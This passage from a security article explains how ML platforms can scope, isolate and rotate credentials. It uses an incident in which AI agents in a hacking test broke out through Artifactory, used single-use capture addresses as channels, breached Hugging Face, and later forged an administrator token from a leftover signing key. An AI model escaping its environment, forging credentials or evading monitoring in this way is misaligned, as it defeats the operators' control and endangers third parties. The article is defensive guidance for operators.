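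A training job needs credentials to read data and save weights. The platform can give it credentials for the job's own identity and block it from accessing the machine's credentials. A token for one dataset is enough for a preview worker.

The worker should also treat a dataset purely as data. It should refuse references to files on its own machine and never evaluate text from an upload. Hatagale suggests a harmless test, uploading a template that contains a simple sum. If the preview shows the answer instead of the sum as written, the worker is evaluating users' text.

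A cluster rule that rejects privileged workloads blocks the most direct route to root access, but Hatagale warns that an intruder can instead use an ordinary workload whose service identity is allowed to read the cluster's secrets. Operators therefore have to review each service identity's permissions as well as each workload's configuration. For example, a storage component does not need permission to start workloads throughout the cluster.

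Operators usually protect signing keys with a key-management service or special hardware that signs tokens on request without revealing the key. An intruder who controls a program with permission to request signatures can still obtain forged tokens, but the service can record each request, and the operator can stop the forging by withdrawing the permission. Withdrawing it would not stop an intruder who had copied the key, because they could keep signing tokens on their own computer.

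### What users' tokens allow on Hugging Face

Hub users face the same choices with their own tokens. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* lists the lifetime of a personal access token as "until revoked", so a forgotten token can stay dangerous for years. The main protection is to limit what the token can do.

Hugging Face users used to have to pick individual permissions for each fine-grained token. Since July 2026 they can start from a preset such as read-only, inference or write, according to Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026). One preset grants full access, and an impatient user may well choose it. Hugging Face also recommends a separate token for each application, so that cancelling one token doesn't cut off the other applications.

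For large files, the hub already has a program exchange its ordinary token for a storage token that expires and is tied to one repository and version (Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*).

Organisations on paid plans can restrict which tokens open their models and data. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* lists three policies.

| Policy | Ordinary read and write tokens | Fine-grained tokens |
|---|---|---|
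| Default | Accepted | Accepted |
| Fine-grained only | Refused | Accepted |
| Administrator approval | Refused | Accepted once an administrator approves them |

The approval policy exempts administrators' own fine-grained tokens from review, so it offers no protection against a thief who has taken over an administrator's account.

On Hugging Face, an organisation's administrator can permanently revoke a member's leaked token, but only for that organisation, so the token still works elsewhere. The owner can delete it altogether. Anyone who finds it can also cancel it completely, through a public function that doesn't check the caller's identity. The function accepts tokens in batches, so a researcher who scanned public datasets could use it to cancel a collection like the 14 that OpenAI's agents found.

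Letting strangers cancel tokens adds little risk, because the caller must already have the token, and cancelling it is the least harmful thing they could do with it. The function also gives the same reply whether or not a token exists, so a thief can't use it to find out which stolen tokens are real.

### Publishing without a stored token

Many teams publish models from a build system, which runs a fixed series of steps whenever someone changes the code. Hugging Face's *GitHub Actions* describes the older method, in which the team stores a write token in the build system. The guide recommends limiting that token to one repository, but anyone who steals it can still change the model until somebody notices.

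Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) describes an alternative that the company introduced in June 2026. The model's owner first registers the code repository that may publish the model. When a build runs, the build provider issues a signed statement that names the repository, branch and workflow (the file that lists the build's steps). The build sends this statement to Hugging Face, which checks the signature, the audience (the service the statement is meant for) and that the details exactly match the owner's entry. If the checks pass, Hugging Face returns a token that can write only to that model's repository and expires after 60 minutes.

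Hugging Face offers a second version of the token for builds that only need to download gated models, whose authors control who may use them. This version can't write anything or read the user's private repositories.

Intruders no longer have a lasting token to steal, but the team now relies on its build system to keep them out. Someone who can change the registered workflow can publish a malicious model with a valid token. The owner also has to register the right build. GitHub, in its instructions for a similar feature at the Python Package Index, warns that naming the wrong repository or workflow is "equivalent to sharing an API token". On Hugging Face, the owner can name just the code repository, but then any branch can publish. Adding the branch and workflow is optional but recommended.

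npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has gone a step further. By default, configurations created since September 3, 2026 allow a build to stage a new version, which a maintainer then has to approve before release. The owner can also permit direct publishing. With the stricter setting, an intruder who hijacks the build can't release anything alone. Hugging Face's repository tokens write directly to the model, so a team that wants a second check has to put it in the build system.

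### Why a closed network still leaks

A network rule can stop a worker from contacting unfamiliar addresses, which makes it harder for an intruder to send instructions or collect results. The rule works best if it blocks every destination except a few approved ones. Hatagale reports that the agents' channels included more than 100 single-use addresses at a public request-capturing service. Nobody could have listed those addresses in advance, but a rule that allowed only approved destinations would have blocked them.

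Approved destinations are the weak point in network restrictions. OpenAI's test environment restricted the agents' internet access but let them reach Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory. According to OpenAI, agents had already used it as a message board in May without exploiting any flaw. They left files for one another using credentials that OpenAI had given them.

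The hypothetical hub has the same problem in a simpler form. Its worker has to return a preview, and an intruder can put anything the worker can read into that preview. No network rule can prevent this without also stopping previews, so the hub has to make sure the worker can't read anything an intruder would want.

### Alerts that someone acts on

A hijacked worker acts under its own legitimate identity, so its log entries can look ordinary. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, advises companies to combine records from the machine with the audit logs of the cluster and the cloud account. Its warning signs include requesting other identities' tokens, reading many secrets quickly and using a cloud credential from a new place. These signs are easier to interpret when each job has its own identity, since a conversion job has no reason to do any of those things.

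SANS, a security training organisation, says the early probes at Hugging Face were each too minor to trigger an escalation. It recommends planting fake credentials. For example, the hub could leave a false database password in its worker. No real program would use it, so any attempt to log in with it is almost certainly an attack. SANS thinks AI agents are particularly easy to catch this way because they struggle to tell decoys from real credentials.

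Operators can also test their alarms by replaying a recorded attack. Hatagale suggests using the Hugging Face intrusion and noting which of its roughly 17,600 actions triggers the first alert. Only 56 of those actions sent data out, so an alarm that detects only outgoing data would have had few chances to catch the agents.

Hugging Face's alerts did not reach the staff on duty, but getting an alert to a person isn't always enough. On June 27, about two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff correctly traced the activity to agents in a hacking test, and the person on call advised against stopping the run as unnecessary. A week later the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline, and investigators only then found that an intruder had administrator access.

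The person who receives an alert needs clear rules on when to stop a job and the authority to stop it. A hub can stop a suspicious preview job automatically, because a false alarm interrupts only one preview. Stopping a week-long training run is more expensive, so it makes sense for a person to decide.

Investigators also need tools that can process attack data. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in those logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

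### Replacing credentials after a break-in

After a break-in, an operator has to replace every credential the intruder could have read, even if there is no evidence that it was used. The operator first has to remove the intruder's access to the machines that store credentials, or the intruder can read the new ones too. The signing key has to be replaced before users' tokens, because an intruder who has the old key can forge more tokens.

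OpenAI's first clean-up missed material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. On July 5 its staff took the compromised Artifactory system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Two weeks later, as Horatau recounts, another model found a signing key and code for forging tokens in a part of the package store that anyone in the environment could read. The model decrypted the key, made itself a new administrator token and then gained full control of a cluster at OpenAI. Clean-up therefore needs to include a search for copies of stolen secrets, particularly in shared storage.

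Narrow, short-lived credentials make it much easier to replace secrets after a compromise. If each job's token expires within minutes, only the long-lived secrets need replacing. A company that has shared one key among many programs has to update them all at once, and will be tempted to put it off.

### What the protections cost

Isolating each job in a fresh worker adds startup time. For example, if the conversion for a preview takes five seconds and a fresh worker takes three seconds to start, each preview takes 60% longer. The hub can hide this delay by keeping a few unused workers ready, but it then pays for idle machines. The delay matters far less for a training run that lasts days.

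Separate identities also need upkeep. When a job fails because it lacks a permission, the quickest fix is to give it broad permissions, and few people go back to narrow them. Tailscale says short-lived credentials from a vault take a lot of work to set up and maintain, and that "when security requires work, people don't do it."

Short-lived tokens can also break existing workflows. Hugging Face's 60-minute publishing token can't be renewed, and the hour starts when the token is issued, so a build that trains a model for five hours should request it just before the upload. Under the approval policy, a researcher gets the same error whether their token is still waiting for approval or an administrator has denied it, and has to open the token's settings page to find out which.

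A good start for a small team is to remove secrets from workers that open users' files and block those workers' access to the metadata service. In the example, these two changes would leave the datasets exposed but cut the described route from the worker to the rest of the cluster.

### Who is responsible for what

A company that runs its own platform has to do all of this itself. On a managed service, the duties are split.

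| Duty | Who can carry it out on a managed service |
|---|---|
| Isolating workers and protecting signing keys | The provider |
| Giving each job a narrow identity | The provider has to offer it, and the customer often has to choose it |
| Deciding who may start or change a job | The customer |
| Limiting and cancelling users' tokens | The provider supplies the controls, and the customer uses them |

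Most disputes are about the second row. On Vertex AI, customers could restrict the permissions that gave viewers a command window, but only if they knew about the problem. Shparaga and Hasson also recommend Google's threat detection for Agent Engine. Customers could not narrow the token scopes that Unit 42 criticised. It seems fair to hold the provider responsible for anything only it can change, and for the defaults that most customers never check.

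Hugging Face offers fine-grained tokens to individual users, but organisation-wide token policies require a paid Team or Enterprise plan, and administrators can permanently revoke a member's token only on Enterprise plans. An organisation on a free plan has to rely on each member to choose a token with narrow permissions and cancel it if it leaks.
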